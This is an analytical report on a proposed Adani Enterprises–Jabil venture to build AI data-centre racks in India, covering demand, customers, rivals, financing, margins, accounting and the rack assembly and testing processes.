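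The claim of more than $50 billion in planned spending in India is much easier to support. KPMG counted $50–55 billion of hyperscaler commitments by the end of March 2026. A list of deals on Sachin Baxi's personal website includes $35 billion from Amazon by 2030, $17.5 billion from Microsoft between 2026 and 2029, and $15 billion from Google. Those three alone total $67.5 billion, so the companies may have understated the planned spending.

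But $50 billion would pay for only one or two gigawatts of AI data centres. Bernstein put the cost of a data centre with its own AI processors at about $45 million per megawatt, which works out to 1.1 gigawatts for $50 billion. The Indian energy company AM Group has budgeted about $25 billion for a one-gigawatt AI site, and at that rate $50 billion would pay for two gigawatts. The planned spending that the companies cite therefore covers at most about one year's output from a two-gigawatt factory, even if the hyperscalers spent all of it on AI sites and bought every rack from the venture.

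### Data protection law and Indian hardware

The June release also linked the Digital Personal Data Protection Act to "increased demand for domestically manufactured hardware". The Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, covers consent, security, data breaches and people's rights over their information. It does not deal with where equipment is made, so a bank could comply fully while using imported servers.

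The Act does not generally require companies to keep data in India. Section 16 allows them to send personal data abroad except to countries that the government restricts. Rules issued in 2025 also let the government order the largest data handlers to keep specified kinds of personal data in the country. KPMG is therefore wrong, or at least much too sweeping, to say the Act requires onshore storage.

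Stricter rules apply to some industries. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store their payment data only in India. Such rules create demand for Indian data centres, and therefore some demand for servers. KPMG cites an estimate that localisation would add 1.8–2 gigawatts by 2027, but that would roughly double the country's capacity, which is growing by only about a third of a gigawatt a year.

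Under the Public Procurement (Preference to Make in India) Order of 2017, government buyers give preference to suppliers whose products have enough local content, generally at least 50%. It would be hard for an AI rack to qualify because its most expensive parts, the processors, are imported.

The government is also a small customer relative to the factory's output. KPMG reports that the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing for researchers and start-ups, has signed up more than 38,000 AI processors. At 72 processors to a 130-kilowatt rack, they would amount to about 70 megawatts, which the factory would produce in less than two weeks at a rate of two gigawatts a year.

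### Who chooses the rack maker

Adani's data centres are not a guaranteed market for its factory, because Adani may own the land, building and power supply without choosing the racks. In a co-location data centre, tenants bring their own servers. Bernstein expects Indian operators to mostly follow this model, leaving hyperscalers with the financial risk of the processors. This is sensible for the operators, since processors are expensive and go out of date quickly.

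The choice usually works like this:

- **A hyperscaler leases the space or builds its own.** It designs or specifies the rack, approves a few manufacturers and divides its orders among them. The landlord's views count for little.
- **A cloud company that rents out AI processors leases the space.** It often buys complete racks from a server brand such as Dell or Supermicro, which may build them itself or use a contract manufacturer. The processor supplier's standard design limits the choice further.
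- **The data centre's owner buys the processors.** The owner then picks the rack supplier, subject to what the processor supplier will support.

The landlord has more control over transformers, switchgear and cooling plant because these belong to the building, so Adani could choose to buy them from the venture. But KPMG notes that hyperscalers set global design standards, so an important tenant could reject equipment it had not approved. Ownership is least clear for coolant distribution units, which may belong to the landlord or arrive with the tenant's racks.

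Hyperscalers will probably make most of these decisions. Axis Capital expects them to account for about 90% of Indian data centre demand by 2030, up from 60% now. They also plan to build 1.4 gigawatts of their own data centres in India by 2029, with no landlord involved, according to JLL's forecast in IANS's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026).

Projects are also getting larger. Those above 100 megawatts made up 33.8% of the Indian pipeline in the third quarter of 2026, up from 21.4% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Mumbai, Hyderabad lead India's shift towards larger data centres* (2026). The venture would compete for a few very large orders, so approval from one company like Google could matter more than dozens of smaller customers.

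### The possible customers

#### Google and Adani's other partners

Google is the most attractive potential buyer. It is working with Adani on an AI campus in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. Outlook Business' *India's Data Centre Boom* describes the campus as the country's largest AI data centre, and Baxi lists it as a one-gigawatt site and Google's largest investment in India. Adani also has plans with Google in Noida and with Microsoft in Hyderabad and Pune.

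Google designs its own AI processors and the systems around them. To sell to Google, the venture would have to join the manufacturers that already build those systems. Adani's relationship with Google as its landlord could get the venture a meeting, and being close to Visakhapatnam could save on freight, but Google would be very unlikely to risk delaying a $15 billion project for the sake of that relationship.

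Adani would have more freedom to choose equipment if it bought the processors itself. In February it promised to reserve "a significant portion of GPU capacity" for Indian start-ups and research institutions (GPUs are the most common type of AI processor). It did not say how much capacity it would reserve or who would own the GPUs. Adani is also planning a second AI data centre with Flipkart, the Indian online retailer. Flipkart is a much smaller buyer than Google and less likely to design its own racks, so it might be an easier first customer.

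#### Jabil's hyperscalers

The venture's greatest commercial advantage is that Jabil has customers who already trust it to build their equipment. By June 2026 it had three hyperscale customers, which it does not name. Amazon is very probably one, because in December 2024 Jabil gave it the right to buy Jabil shares, tied to how much Amazon buys from Jabil. Amazon's pledge to India is also the largest of the three that Baxi lists.

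The third customer, which Jabil won in the quarter that ended in May 2026, is the most relevant to India. Dastoor expected it to bring in a couple of hundred million dollars of revenue in fiscal 2027 and $1 billion or more in fiscal 2028, when he hopes the Indian venture will start to contribute. In June, Jabil was still deciding where to build for this customer, and North Carolina was one option.

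Dastoor said Jabil typically wins one kind of work, does it well and then adds others. The second hyperscaler began that way and now has equipment built in Mexico. An Indian plant could start the same way, with power equipment or simple servers for an existing customer, and move to full AI racks later. This would be slower than winning a gigawatt order at the outset, but it is much more likely to happen.

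Jabil's expansion elsewhere makes it less likely to send orders to India, since it will presumably want to first fill the factories it has already paid for. In June it was adding 10% to its global factory space, including new capacity in North Carolina and Memphis. Dastoor expected the North Carolina plant's revenue to run at $1 billion to $3 billion a year over its first three years, but Jabil had booked only one customer for it.

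#### Other Indian developers

Reliance Industries, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate, is building a three-gigawatt AI data centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat, at a reported cost of $20–30 billion. Outlook Business reports that Reliance, Adani and the telecoms company Bharti Airtel are likely to control 35–40% of the market. Reliance is big enough to be an excellent customer, but it competes with Adani in data centres and energy. By ordering racks, Reliance would show a company half-owned by Adani how much computing capacity it was installing and when.

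Reliance may not choose the equipment itself. Meta agreed in June 2026 to lease a 168-megawatt AI facility that Reliance is building at Jamnagar, according to Baxi, and Meta designs much of its own data centre hardware.

AM Group is a smaller developer but may be a better fit. In January, AM Group (2026) announced a one-gigawatt site in Greater Noida with about 500,000 AI processors. It expects the first capacity in 2028 and the rest by 2030. Its budget and its plan to offer access to processors suggest that it would own at least some of them, so it could choose who builds the racks. The timing also suits a factory that is meant to be producing in fiscal 2028. But AM Group's project also rests on a memorandum, signed with the state government of Uttar Pradesh, so the factory would be relying on a project that is itself uncertain.

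### Rivals in India

Several companies had started or announced server production in India before Adani and Jabil announced their plan. Those earlier announcements are from one to more than three years old, so some of the companies may now be making considerably more.

| Company | Product and place | Stage | Stated scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | AI servers, Puducherry | Announced in September 2024 at an existing plant | 50,000 AI servers and 2,400 GPU servers a year |
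| Netweb Technologies | Servers using Nvidia technology, Faridabad | In production | Order worth Rs 1,734 crore in September 2025 |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, with VVDN | General-purpose servers, Manesar | Announced in July 2023 | $1 billion of servers over five years |
| Adani Enterprises and Jabil | AI racks, servers, power and cooling equipment | Non-binding MoU | "Multi-gigawatt", with no period |

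If the Adani and Jabil factory reached its planned scale, it would operate on a much larger scale than any of the three rivals. None of them measures its output in gigawatts, but Lenovo's can be roughly converted. If an ordinary AI server draws one kilowatt and a large GPU server draws ten, Lenovo's planned annual output would come to about 74 megawatts, less than 4% of two gigawatts. Netweb's order for the IndiaAI Mission was worth nearly $200 million, and Jabil's AI business is about 70 times that size.

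The existing makers have some advantages for smaller Indian orders. Netweb has a working factory and a record with the government, and Lenovo has a brand that Indian businesses already buy. A university that wants 20 servers has little reason to wait for a joint venture that hasn't been formed. The venture would probably do better to leave that market alone, since a large rack plant is poorly suited to small, varied orders.

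Foxconn could be a much more serious competitor. It builds more AI servers than any other company, supplies the same hyperscalers that Jabil wants and already runs very large iPhone plants in India. It has the staff, suppliers and government contacts to start making racks there if its customers ask for them. The venture would also compete for export orders with Taiwanese manufacturers such as Quanta and Wiwynn, which have supplied hyperscalers for years and have plants closer to the American market. To win those orders, an Indian plant would have to be cheaper or faster, or have spare capacity when its competitors' plants were full.

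## Paying for the factory and earning a return

Adani Enterprises and Jabil could probably each afford half of a first factory. A comparable Jabil expansion in the United States has a budget of $500 million, and half of that is less than Jabil spent on share buybacks in a single quarter. Paying for the parts is harder, because AI racks are so expensive that unfinished ones could tie up more money than the building and machines, and the profit on each rack is small.

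### How a contract manufacturer makes money

A contract manufacturer charges its customers for parts, labour and the use of its factory, plus a small margin. In the quarter that ended on February 28, 2026, Jabil had revenue of $8,282 million and spent $7,536 million of it on materials, factory wages and running its plants (Jabil, 2026). That left $9 of every $100 of revenue to cover management, sales staff, research and profit.

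Jabil prefers to measure its profit by core operating margin, which is operating income as a share of revenue, excluding items such as restructuring costs, staff share awards and the amortisation of acquired assets. In June 2026 Jabil expected a core margin of about 5.8% for fiscal 2026 and more than 6% for fiscal 2027. The margin is lower under standard US accounting rules. Baystreet.ca's *Jabil Capsizes on Q4 Figures* gives operating income of $1.7 billion on fiscal 2026 revenue of $36 billion, or 4.7%.

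With margins this thin, a manufacturer earns a good return only if its annual sales are several times the money it has invested. Suppose it has $1 million invested in equipment and parts. At a 5.8% margin, sales of $2 million a year would earn it $116,000, a return of about 12%. Sales of $5 million would earn $290,000, or 29%. A factory running at half capacity can therefore be a poor investment even if it makes a profit on every rack.

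### Jabil's AI business

AI brought in about 38% of Jabil's revenue in fiscal 2026, if the company met its June forecast of $13.6 billion. Dastoor expected AI revenue to grow at a similar rate in fiscal 2027, according to LSEG. Growth of 50% would bring AI revenue to about $20 billion, or 46% of Jabil's forecast total of $44.5 billion. AI would account for about $6.8 billion of the $8.5 billion increase in the company's revenue.

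Jabil also expects adjusted earnings of $17.55 a share in fiscal 2027, according to Reuters' *Jabil forecasts full-year results above estimates on AI data center demand*. That is about a third more than in fiscal 2026. Its forecasts for the year cannot depend much on the Indian venture, which Dastoor does not expect to contribute meaningfully before fiscal 2028. Jabil can afford to invest in India, but it could also delay or withdraw without much effect on those forecasts.

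Jabil's sales are fairly concentrated. Its five largest customers provided about 36% of revenue in fiscal 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Concentration of Risk and Segment Data*. By the end of fiscal 2026, four customers were each generating more than $1 billion a year in AI revenue, according to StockStory's *JBL Q3 Deep Dive* (2026).

The Indian venture would be much more exposed, because it might open with only one or two large customers. A customer that buys nearly everything a factory makes can push prices down, and if it delays a new product, the factory has nothing to build. Jabil as a whole can withstand such a delay because it also makes medical devices and car parts.

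### What a factory might cost

The best guide to the cost is an expansion that Jabil announced in June 2025. It planned to spend $500 million over several years in the south-eastern United States to serve cloud and AI data centre customers. The North Carolina plant is central to the plan, and Dastoor expects the plant's annual sales to reach about $3 billion in its third year. If that plant took the whole $500 million, each dollar invested would support about $6 of annual sales.

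The Indian venture could start smaller. Jabil's planned Mississippi plant, in an existing building, has a budget of just over $119 million. Construction and wages would cost less in India than in either state, but the machines for soldering circuit boards and testing racks cost about the same anywhere.

Jabil told investors in June that it expected to keep capital spending at 1.5–2% of revenue. On the fiscal 2027 forecast, that is:

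1.5% × $44.5 billion ≈ $670 million

2% × $44.5 billion ≈ $890 million

Jabil's capital spending budget for fiscal 2027 has to cover all its sites around the world. It is already much larger than the $322 million, or 1.1% of revenue, that AlphaStreet reports for fiscal 2025. Quartr's *Jabil (JBL) Q3 2026 earnings summary* gives a range of 1.0–1.5% of revenue for fiscal 2026. If the Indian factory cost $500 million over two years and the partners borrowed nothing, Jabil's half would be $125 million a year, or 14–19% of the fiscal 2027 budget.

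An analyst on the June call said a multi-gigawatt factory sounded too expensive for a company that spends so little on its plants. Dastoor replied that the scale would be "enormous" but that he was still comfortable with 1.5–2%. He argued that Jabil already knew what the equipment cost from its experience with these products. That is a fair answer for a first production line, but it holds for a full-scale factory only if someone else pays for most of the parts.

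### What each partner might earn

As an illustration, take a venture that sells $1 billion of equipment a year at the 5.8% margin that Jabil expected for fiscal 2026:

$1 billion × 5.8% = $58 million of operating income

$58 million ÷ 2 = $29 million for each partner, before interest and tax

Many Indian companies pay corporate tax of about 25%, which would reduce each half to about $22 million if the venture had no debt. India could also tax the dividends the venture paid to Jabil, at up to 15% under the tax treaty with the United States. At that rate, Jabil would receive about $18 million from $1 billion of sales.

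That is very little for a company of Jabil's size. At a 6% margin on its forecast revenue, Jabil would have core operating income of about $2.7 billion in fiscal 2027. The venture would need sales of about $4.6 billion a year, at a 5.8% margin, for Jabil's half to add 5% to that income. Jabil could also earn money by licensing its designs to the venture or selling it parts. Those payments would go to Jabil alone, so Adani Enterprises has good reason to negotiate hard over them.

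The choice of products could improve the margin. Dastoor said that Hanley Energy Group, the power equipment company that Jabil recently bought, has a double-digit margin. At a 10% margin, $200 million of power equipment would earn $20 million, more than a third of the $58 million that the venture would make on $1 billion of average Jabil products. The transformers and power distribution units on the venture's list could therefore make up a larger share of its profits than of its sales.

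The first year's results would probably be worse than any of these figures. A new plant pays for staff, rent and machines before it has enough orders to cover them, and Dastoor acknowledged that Jabil's new plants were lowering its margins for this reason. Jabil can spread such costs across the whole company, but the venture would report a loss, and the partners might have to put in more money.

### The cost of holding parts

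Manufacturers measure inventory as the number of days of production costs tied up in parts, unfinished products and finished goods. Jabil had 84 days of inventory at the end of May 2026. Customer deposits covered 16 of those days, so Jabil was financing the other 68 with its own money or its suppliers' credit. Its normal target is 55–60 days.

For a business with production costs of $10 billion a year, 68 days would tie up:

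$10 billion × 68 ÷ 365 ≈ $1.9 billion

At 84 days it would be $2.3 billion, and about $1.5–1.6 billion at Jabil's target. Suppliers normally wait some weeks for payment, which covers part of this, but customers also take time to pay.

Late shipments can raise the total quickly. Jabil missed its target in May mainly because finished equipment was still in its warehouses, and Dastoor said a couple of hundred million dollars of revenue moved into the next quarter as a result. Shortages could have the same effect in India. Lead times for advanced circuit boards and some kinds of memory were already growing in June, and an expensive rack can't leave the factory if it lacks even one cheap part.

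The figures below are rough estimates of the return on the factory and its inventory combined. They assume a $500 million factory, a 5.8% margin and 68 days of inventory, and leave out other working capital.

| Annual sales | Operating income | Factory and inventory | Return before interest and tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $58 million | $675 million | 9% |
| $3 billion | $174 million | $1,026 million | 17% |

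At $1 billion of sales, the return is roughly what an Indian company might pay to borrow, so the partners would earn almost nothing for taking a lot of risk. At $3 billion, the return is respectable. The partners should therefore want firm orders before they build, and adding one production line at a time makes more sense than opening the plant at full size.

### When customers supply the chips

A large customer often buys the AI processors itself and sends them to the factory. The industry calls these consigned parts. The customer owns them throughout, so the manufacturer does not pay for them or count their value as revenue.

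Press reports have estimated that a rack with 72 of Nvidia's recent processors costs around $3 million or more. At $3 million each, $1 billion would buy about 333 racks. The table below compares a venture that buys every part with one whose customers consign 80% of the parts and equipment by value. The 80% is an assumption, chosen because processors and their memory make up most of the cost of a rack.

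| | Venture buys everything | Customers consign 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Racks built | 333 | 333 |
| Recorded sales | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Inventory at 68 days | $175 million | $35 million |
| Operating income at a 5.8% margin | $58 million | $12 million |
| Margin needed to earn $58 million | 5.8% | 29% |

Consignment removes most of the inventory, and with it the risk that expensive chips lose value in storage. But the factory needs the same building, machines and engineers to assemble the racks. If it charged only 5.8% on its much smaller sales, it would earn far too little to pay for them. Manufacturers therefore charge a higher percentage on consigned work, though 29% is well beyond what a hyperscaler would normally accept. At 10%, the venture would earn $20 million on these racks.

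The 5.8% figure is an average across Jabil's whole business, some of which uses consigned parts. A venture that bought costly processors and passed them on would probably earn less than 5.8% on the total, because customers resist paying a markup on chips whose price they know. The $58 million is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a likely result.

Consignment is probably unavoidable at the scale the companies have described. Producing two gigawatts of equipment a year would mean building about 15,400 of the example racks, worth $46 billion at $3 million each. Jabil forecasts less revenue than that for its entire business in fiscal 2027. Holding 68 days of inventory would cost about $8 billion. If 80% of the value were consigned, sales would fall to about $9.2 billion and inventory to $1.6 billion.

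If each dollar of investment supported $6 of sales, as it might in North Carolina, the full-scale factory would cost about $1.5 billion. Inventory would bring the total to $3.1 billion, or nearly $1.6 billion for each partner before any loans. Jabil had $1.4 billion in cash at the end of May 2026. This very rough calculation suggests that the partners could pay for a first phase themselves but would need loans, customer deposits or both to go much further.

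The venture could report revenue of $1 billion or $200 million from the same factory, depending on who buys the chips. Any revenue forecast it announces will mean little without that information.

### How half a company appears in the accounts

If the partners share control, each will probably use the equity method to account for the venture. Each would record its investment as a single asset and its share of the venture's after-tax profit as a single line in its income statement. It would not add the venture's sales, inventory or debt to its own. Adani Enterprises already accounts for its half of AdaniConneX this way.

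If the venture had $1 billion of sales and no debt, Jabil would report about $22 million of profit from it and no revenue. Its share of start-up losses would likewise reduce its profit but not its revenue. The factory's construction costs would not count as Jabil's capital spending, because Jabil's payments into the venture would be an investment in another company. Dastoor could therefore keep capital spending within the 1.5–2% he promised whatever the factory cost, so that percentage is a poor guide to how much money Jabil has at risk.

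Jabil might instead have to consolidate the venture, which means adding all of the venture's sales, assets and debt to its own and then deducting Adani's half of the profit. US accounting rules can require this of a partner without a majority of the shares if it directs the venture's most important activities and bears much of the risk. Jabil could meet that test if it ran the factory alone and guaranteed the venture's loans.

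Jabil would have good reason to avoid this. At the end of February 2026 it had only about $1.3 billion of shareholders' equity against $20.6 billion of assets, partly because it has bought back many of its own shares. It also wants to keep its investment-grade credit rating. In May its debt was a comfortable 1.3 times its annual core earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Several billion dollars of Indian inventory and loans would make both ratios considerably worse.

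### The fiscal 2028 timetable

When Dastoor gave his fiscal 2028 estimate on June 17, 2026, he stressed that there was no definitive framework with Adani yet. He said the main constraint would be building enough capacity. Press reports of Jabil's September results and of the October signing gave no newer date. FN2's *Jabil Inc. earnings overview* lists the company's next results for December 16, 2026, when it could give one.

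The timetable for Jabil's North Carolina expansion helps show whether fiscal 2028 is realistic. Jabil announced that expansion in June 2025 and expected the plant to be fully running in January 2027, about 19 months later. If Adani Enterprises and Jabil signed their main contracts in January 2027 and kept to the same pace, their factory would be fully running in August 2028, the last month of fiscal 2028. Fiscal 2029 would then be the first full year of production.

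The partners could save time by taking over a finished building, as Jabil would now prefer to do for any further expansion in North Carolina. They could just as easily lose time negotiating with each other, which Jabil did not have to do there. A few sales in fiscal 2028 seem plausible if the partners sign soon, but meaningful profits that year seem unlikely.

### Whether Adani Enterprises can pay its half

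Funding half of a $500 million factory would cost Adani Enterprises about Rs 2,250 crore, at Rs 90 to the dollar. That is around 6% of the Rs 35,000–40,000 crore it plans to invest in each of the next two years. A project of this size would not strain the company, though it would have to compete for money with the projects already in that plan.

The overall investment plan is a much bigger strain. In the year to March 2025, Adani Enterprises earned about Rs 16,700 crore before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Even if that has since grown by half, it would cover only about two-thirds of the planned spending, before the company paid any interest or tax. It has to raise the rest by borrowing, issuing shares or selling businesses, so its debt is likely to keep rising while it builds.

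In December 2025 Adani Enterprises completed a rights issue, an offer of new shares to existing shareholders, worth about Rs 24,900 crore. But it has lost investors' confidence quickly before. In February 2023 it cancelled a fully subscribed share sale of Rs 20,000 crore after Hindenburg Research, an American short seller, accused the Adani group of fraud and the share prices of the group's companies collapsed. The group denied the accusations.

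Loans for the factory may be harder to get than loans for Adani's usual projects. An airport collects fees for decades, so banks will lend a large part of its cost. A rack factory might have orders for only a year or two, and its test equipment could go out of date with the next generation of processors. Lenders would probably ask for a long contract with a hyperscaler or for guarantees from Adani Enterprises and Jabil. If the partners gave guarantees, they would be risking more than they had invested.

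### The US cases involving Gautam Adani

In November 2024, US prosecutors announced criminal charges against Gautam Adani, his nephew Sagar Adani and several others. The prosecutors alleged a plan to pay Indian officials more than $250 million in bribes for solar power contracts, and said the Adanis had hidden this from American investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, sued the two Adanis over the same events. Both cases concerned Adani Green Energy, not Adani Enterprises or Jabil.

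The Adani Group called the allegations baseless and said it would pursue every legal remedy. It also stressed that prosecutors had not charged Gautam or Sagar Adani under the US law against bribing foreign officials. The two faced charges of securities and wire fraud.

The SEC's case moved slowly at first. In February 2025 the regulator asked the Indian government to help deliver its complaint, and in January 2026 it was still trying to settle how to deliver it. Both cases may have changed or ended since then, so anyone assessing the venture would need to check the records of the federal court for the Eastern District of New York before treating either as a current risk.

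In the first weeks after the charges, Adani Green Energy dropped a $600 million bond sale. The French energy company TotalEnergies, one of its largest shareholders, said it would put no new money into its Adani investments until the consequences of the charges were clearer.

The charges did not deter Jabil, which announced its alliance with Adani about a year and a half later. As a listed American company, it would still want strong protections in the contracts, such as the right to inspect the venture's payments and to leave if its partner broke anti-corruption laws. Its hyperscale customers and the venture's banks would probably run their own checks. A conviction or large penalty would make Jabil, the customers and the banks much harder to satisfy, while a dismissal or settlement would remove most of the legal risk.

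### How investors and analysts responded

Only two analysts on Jabil's June call asked about the Indian plan, and Dastoor could not give figures to either. Jabil's shares hardly moved that day, according to FN2, although the company reported good results and raised its forecast.

The shares fell more sharply after the September results, from $319.09 to $289.21, or about 9%. StockStory attributed the fall to worries about whether Jabil could sustain its rapid growth. Investors were not reacting to the Indian venture, because the companies signed their memorandum two weeks later, but the fall suggests they were already nervous about how quickly Jabil was adding factories.

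Adani Enterprises' shares rose 26.59% in the six months to the day of the signing, according to Moneycontrol Hindi. Almost all of that rise must have come before the news, and many other things could have raised the company's value, including its airports, mines and data centres.

Insider Monkey's *Jabil (JBL) Guides to 24% Growth* made the most direct criticism a week after the signing. The investment website noted that the deal was only a framework with no stated investment, and asked whether Jabil's move into AI hardware would raise its profits as well as its sales. Jabil has done well with the thin margins that are normal for a contract manufacturer, but they would be more dangerous in India, where one late order could cost a new factory with one or two customers a year's profit.

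## Building and testing AI racks

Jabil already builds AI racks in the United States, so an Indian plant would mostly copy work the company knows well. Assembling a rack takes care and patience more than specialised machinery. Testing is harder to set up, because each rack has to run at full power before it leaves the factory. A plant making one gigawatt of racks a year might need about 14 megawatts of electricity for its test hall alone. Rack designs are changing so quickly that the first racks from an Indian factory will probably each draw far more than 130 kilowatts.

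### The integration levels

Electronics makers often number the stages of building a server from 1 to 12. The numbers quickly show how much of the work a factory does, though they are a convention and not a formal standard. The Taiwanese server maker GIGABYTE warns in *Server Manufacturing Levels* that the scope of each level varies by manufacturer. The table combines GIGABYTE's descriptions with those of two American server builders, AMAX and Equus.

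| Level | What the factory has built | Typical tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A case with a motherboard, power supply and cooling, but not all of its processors and memory | Power-on |
| 7 | The same with expansion cards, such as GPUs | Each card works |
| 8 | The same with storage drives | Each drive works |
| 9 | The same with network cards | Each network card works |
| 10 | A complete server | Start-up, firmware, stress |
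| 11 | A full rack of servers, switches, power and cabling | Rack power, cooling and networking |
| 12 | Several racks connected as a cluster | Network speed, long stress runs |

Surface-mount work comes before level 6 because it produces the boards that go into the case. Box-build covers most of the work from level 6 to level 11. The venture would have to reach level 11 to sell the racks it has announced. It has also promised to install and commission equipment, which would require level 12 work at the customer's site.

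### From circuit board to server

To assemble a circuit board, a printer pushes solder paste through a stencil onto the bare board's metal pads, machines place the components on the paste, and an oven melts the solder. The machines do nearly all of the handling, so the scarce workers are the engineers who program them and set the oven temperatures. Large AI boards are hard to solder because they bend slightly as they heat, which can leave an open joint under one corner of a big chip. Cameras detect a crooked component immediately, but finding a bad joint under a chip takes an X-ray. Some weak joints pass every test and fail only when the board gets hot inside a running server.

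Jabil has plenty of experience with this stage. In September 2025, it told investors that it had more than 400 surface-mount lines worldwide and several thousand cameras of its own design inspecting products on the line (Jabil, 2025).

Workers then build the servers, which in most AI racks are flat trays that slide into the cabinet. They fix the board into the tray and add drives and network cards. They also clamp cold plates, metal blocks with liquid running through them, onto the processors. This work requires torque-controlled screwdrivers, steady hands and protection against static electricity. If a cold plate sits unevenly, the chip beneath it overheats and slows down under load. A loose connector usually shows up sooner, when the server starts and does not detect one of its parts.

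Instrumental's *NVIDIA Case Study*, from a company that sells inspection technology to factories, describes the work as largely manual. It counts more than 30 trays in a rack and hundreds of connectors in each tray. Suppose that there are 30 trays with 200 connectors each, or 6,000 in all, and that one connector in 10,000 is faulty. The chance that a rack has at least one bad connector is:

1 − 0.9999^6,000 ≈ 45%

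If only one connector in 100,000 were faulty, the chance would fall to about 6%. A factory therefore needs an extremely low error rate. It makes sense to test every tray before putting it into a rack, because a faulty connector is much harder to find in a full rack and holds up the other trays during the search.

Some of Jabil's rivals are automating this stage. *Wiwynn brings cobots to L10 server assembly* (Lee, 2026) reported that Wiwynn was introducing collaborative robots, which work alongside people, at its plants in El Paso, Texas, and in Mexico. If robots take over much of tray assembly, India's lower wages will matter less.

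### Filling the rack

M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025), a set of Nvidia slides, describes the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. The rack has 18 compute trays, plus nine switch trays that connect the GPUs to one another. Eight power shelves convert the incoming supply to direct current, which a bus bar at the back carries to the trays.

Workers slide each tray in until it meets the connectors behind it. They need lifting equipment because a full rack weighs well over a tonne. The cabinet has to be built to tight tolerances, since a tray that goes in crooked can bend a connector and damage both sides of it, leaving a tray without power or a GPU cut off from the others.

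The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection, which in these racks runs through thousands of copper wires behind the trays. A broken wire is easy to detect because a link is missing, but a link with a poor contact may still work while dropping data and slowing down the whole rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, citing the Financial Times, reported that manufacturers found connection problems like these in their own tests of the previous generation, the GB200. Foxconn, Dell and others had to solve them, along with overheating and leaks, before they could ship in quantity in 2025. Those companies had years of experience with servers, so a new Indian team should expect similar trouble with its first new design.

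Other cables connect the rack to the data centre's network and its management systems. Connecting them is simple but easy to get wrong, and a cable in the wrong port may go unnoticed until two racks cannot exchange data. AMAX's *Rack Integration Services* includes a document for every rack that lists the serial numbers and both ends of each cable, with diagrams and photographs. An engineer in Visakhapatnam could use such a record to find a fault without tracing the cables by hand.

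### Cooling connections and leak tests

Vertical pipes called manifolds run down the rack and feed liquid to each tray through couplings that close when disconnected. The factory normally first tests the pipework for leaks by filling it with pressurised gas and watching for a drop in pressure, because leaking gas does not harm the electronics. Workers then fill the loop with coolant and check the flow.

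A damaged seal or a partly engaged coupling will leak. The GB300 rack has a pan at the bottom to catch escaping liquid. A scrap of plastic or metal in the pipe can block a cold plate without causing a leak, and the only sign is a hot chip or a low flow reading. Technicians therefore need a good plumber's habits, such as keeping every pipe end clean, as well as an electronics worker's.

Racks that pass their factory tests can still leak later. Tom's Hardware's *Large scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start in September* described coolant leaks in GB200 racks as widespread, though customers were still buying them. In June 2026, CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing, described a valve assembly it had designed for each rack. The assembly tracks flow, temperature, pressure and leaks, and can shut off one rack without disturbing its neighbours. The venture's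 customers may want their racks to work with such equipment, in which case the factory would have to test for it.

### Loading the software

The factory then loads the firmware, which controls the hardware directly, and often the customer's operating system. Every tray needs compatible versions. If they aren't compatible, a rack can start normally and then crash when all the GPUs begin working together, and the crash is easily mistaken for a hardware fault. Flex, an American rival of Jabil, also sets network addresses and configures the switches at this stage.

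The test equipment is cheap and consists of a server, a network and a large library of test programs. Staff are harder to find, because they have to understand both the customer's software and the hardware. India has many software engineers, so an Indian plant would probably find this stage the easiest to recruit for.

### Running at full power

The most demanding test is the burn-in, when the factory runs every processor hard for hours or days to provoke failures that would otherwise happen at the customer's site. A weak power supply trips, a badly cooled chip slows down, or a GPU starts making memory errors. One slow GPU in a 72-GPU rack often makes the other 71 wait.

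Testing a complete rack can reveal faults that testing single servers would miss. For Nvidia's newest rack, ASUS tests the NVLink connections, power delivery and liquid cooling as well as the individual servers. Lenovo also retests water-cooled racks as a whole after fitting the cooling in the factory, according to Lenovo Press.

The test hall has to work like a small data centre, with equipment to supply power and coolant and remove heat. ServeTheHome's *ASUS thermal lab tour 2026 testing AI servers* (2026) describes rows of racks with power running overhead and cooling pipes under a raised floor. ASUS also has a large climate chamber, which is so loud at full capacity that staff monitor long tests from outside. Wiwynn is adding a central heat exchange system to support its tests of liquid-cooled racks, according to Lee.

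Manufacturers normally use some tests only to approve a design or check samples, including the vibration, repeated heating and cooling, and corrosion tests listed in Wiwynn's *Rack Integration*. Outside laboratories also certify designs for safety. In September 2026 the Taiwanese laboratory BTL was planning a new plant for testing high-power AI equipment, which it expected to take orders from the fourth quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Taiwan's BTL builds new plant for high-power AI server testing*). Laboratories that can handle such equipment are busy, so the venture would be wise to book its first certification early.

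### Packing and installation

Before shipping a rack, workers usually drain the coolant, lock the trays in place and bolt the rack to a cushioned pallet inside a custom crate. Sensors on the crate record heavy shocks. The main risk is that a connector or coupling works loose on the road, so a rack that passed every factory test can leak or lose a link at the customer's site.

Good preparation in the factory can make installation quick. Dell (2026) says its tested racks can run workloads just over six hours after they arrive. According to an industry report reposted on the forum SemiWiki, early GB200 racks took around five to seven working days to install and crashed frequently afterwards. The report is second-hand, but it fits the other accounts of that generation.

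### How much electricity testing would need

The average load of the test hall depends on how many gigawatts of racks the factory makes in a year and how long it tests each one:

Average test load = annual rack capacity × test days ÷ 365

With a two-day test at full load, a plant making one gigawatt a year would need:

1,000 megawatts × 2 ÷ 365 ≈ 5.5 megawatts

About 42 of the year's 7,700 example racks would be being tested at any moment. At $3 million each, they would be worth about $127 million.

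The two-day test length is an assumption, because rack makers seldom publish how long their tests take. CoreWeave (2026) announced that it had validated the first of Nvidia's newest racks and called the process rigorous, but did not say how long it took. Burn-in on ordinary servers commonly takes one to three days. A new factory would probably test for longer at first, and its customers might insist on it.

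| Full-load test | Average test load for 1 GW a year | Example racks on test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.7 MW | 21 |
| 2 days | 5.5 MW | 42 |
| 4 days | 11 MW | 84 |
| 7 days | 19.2 MW | 148 |

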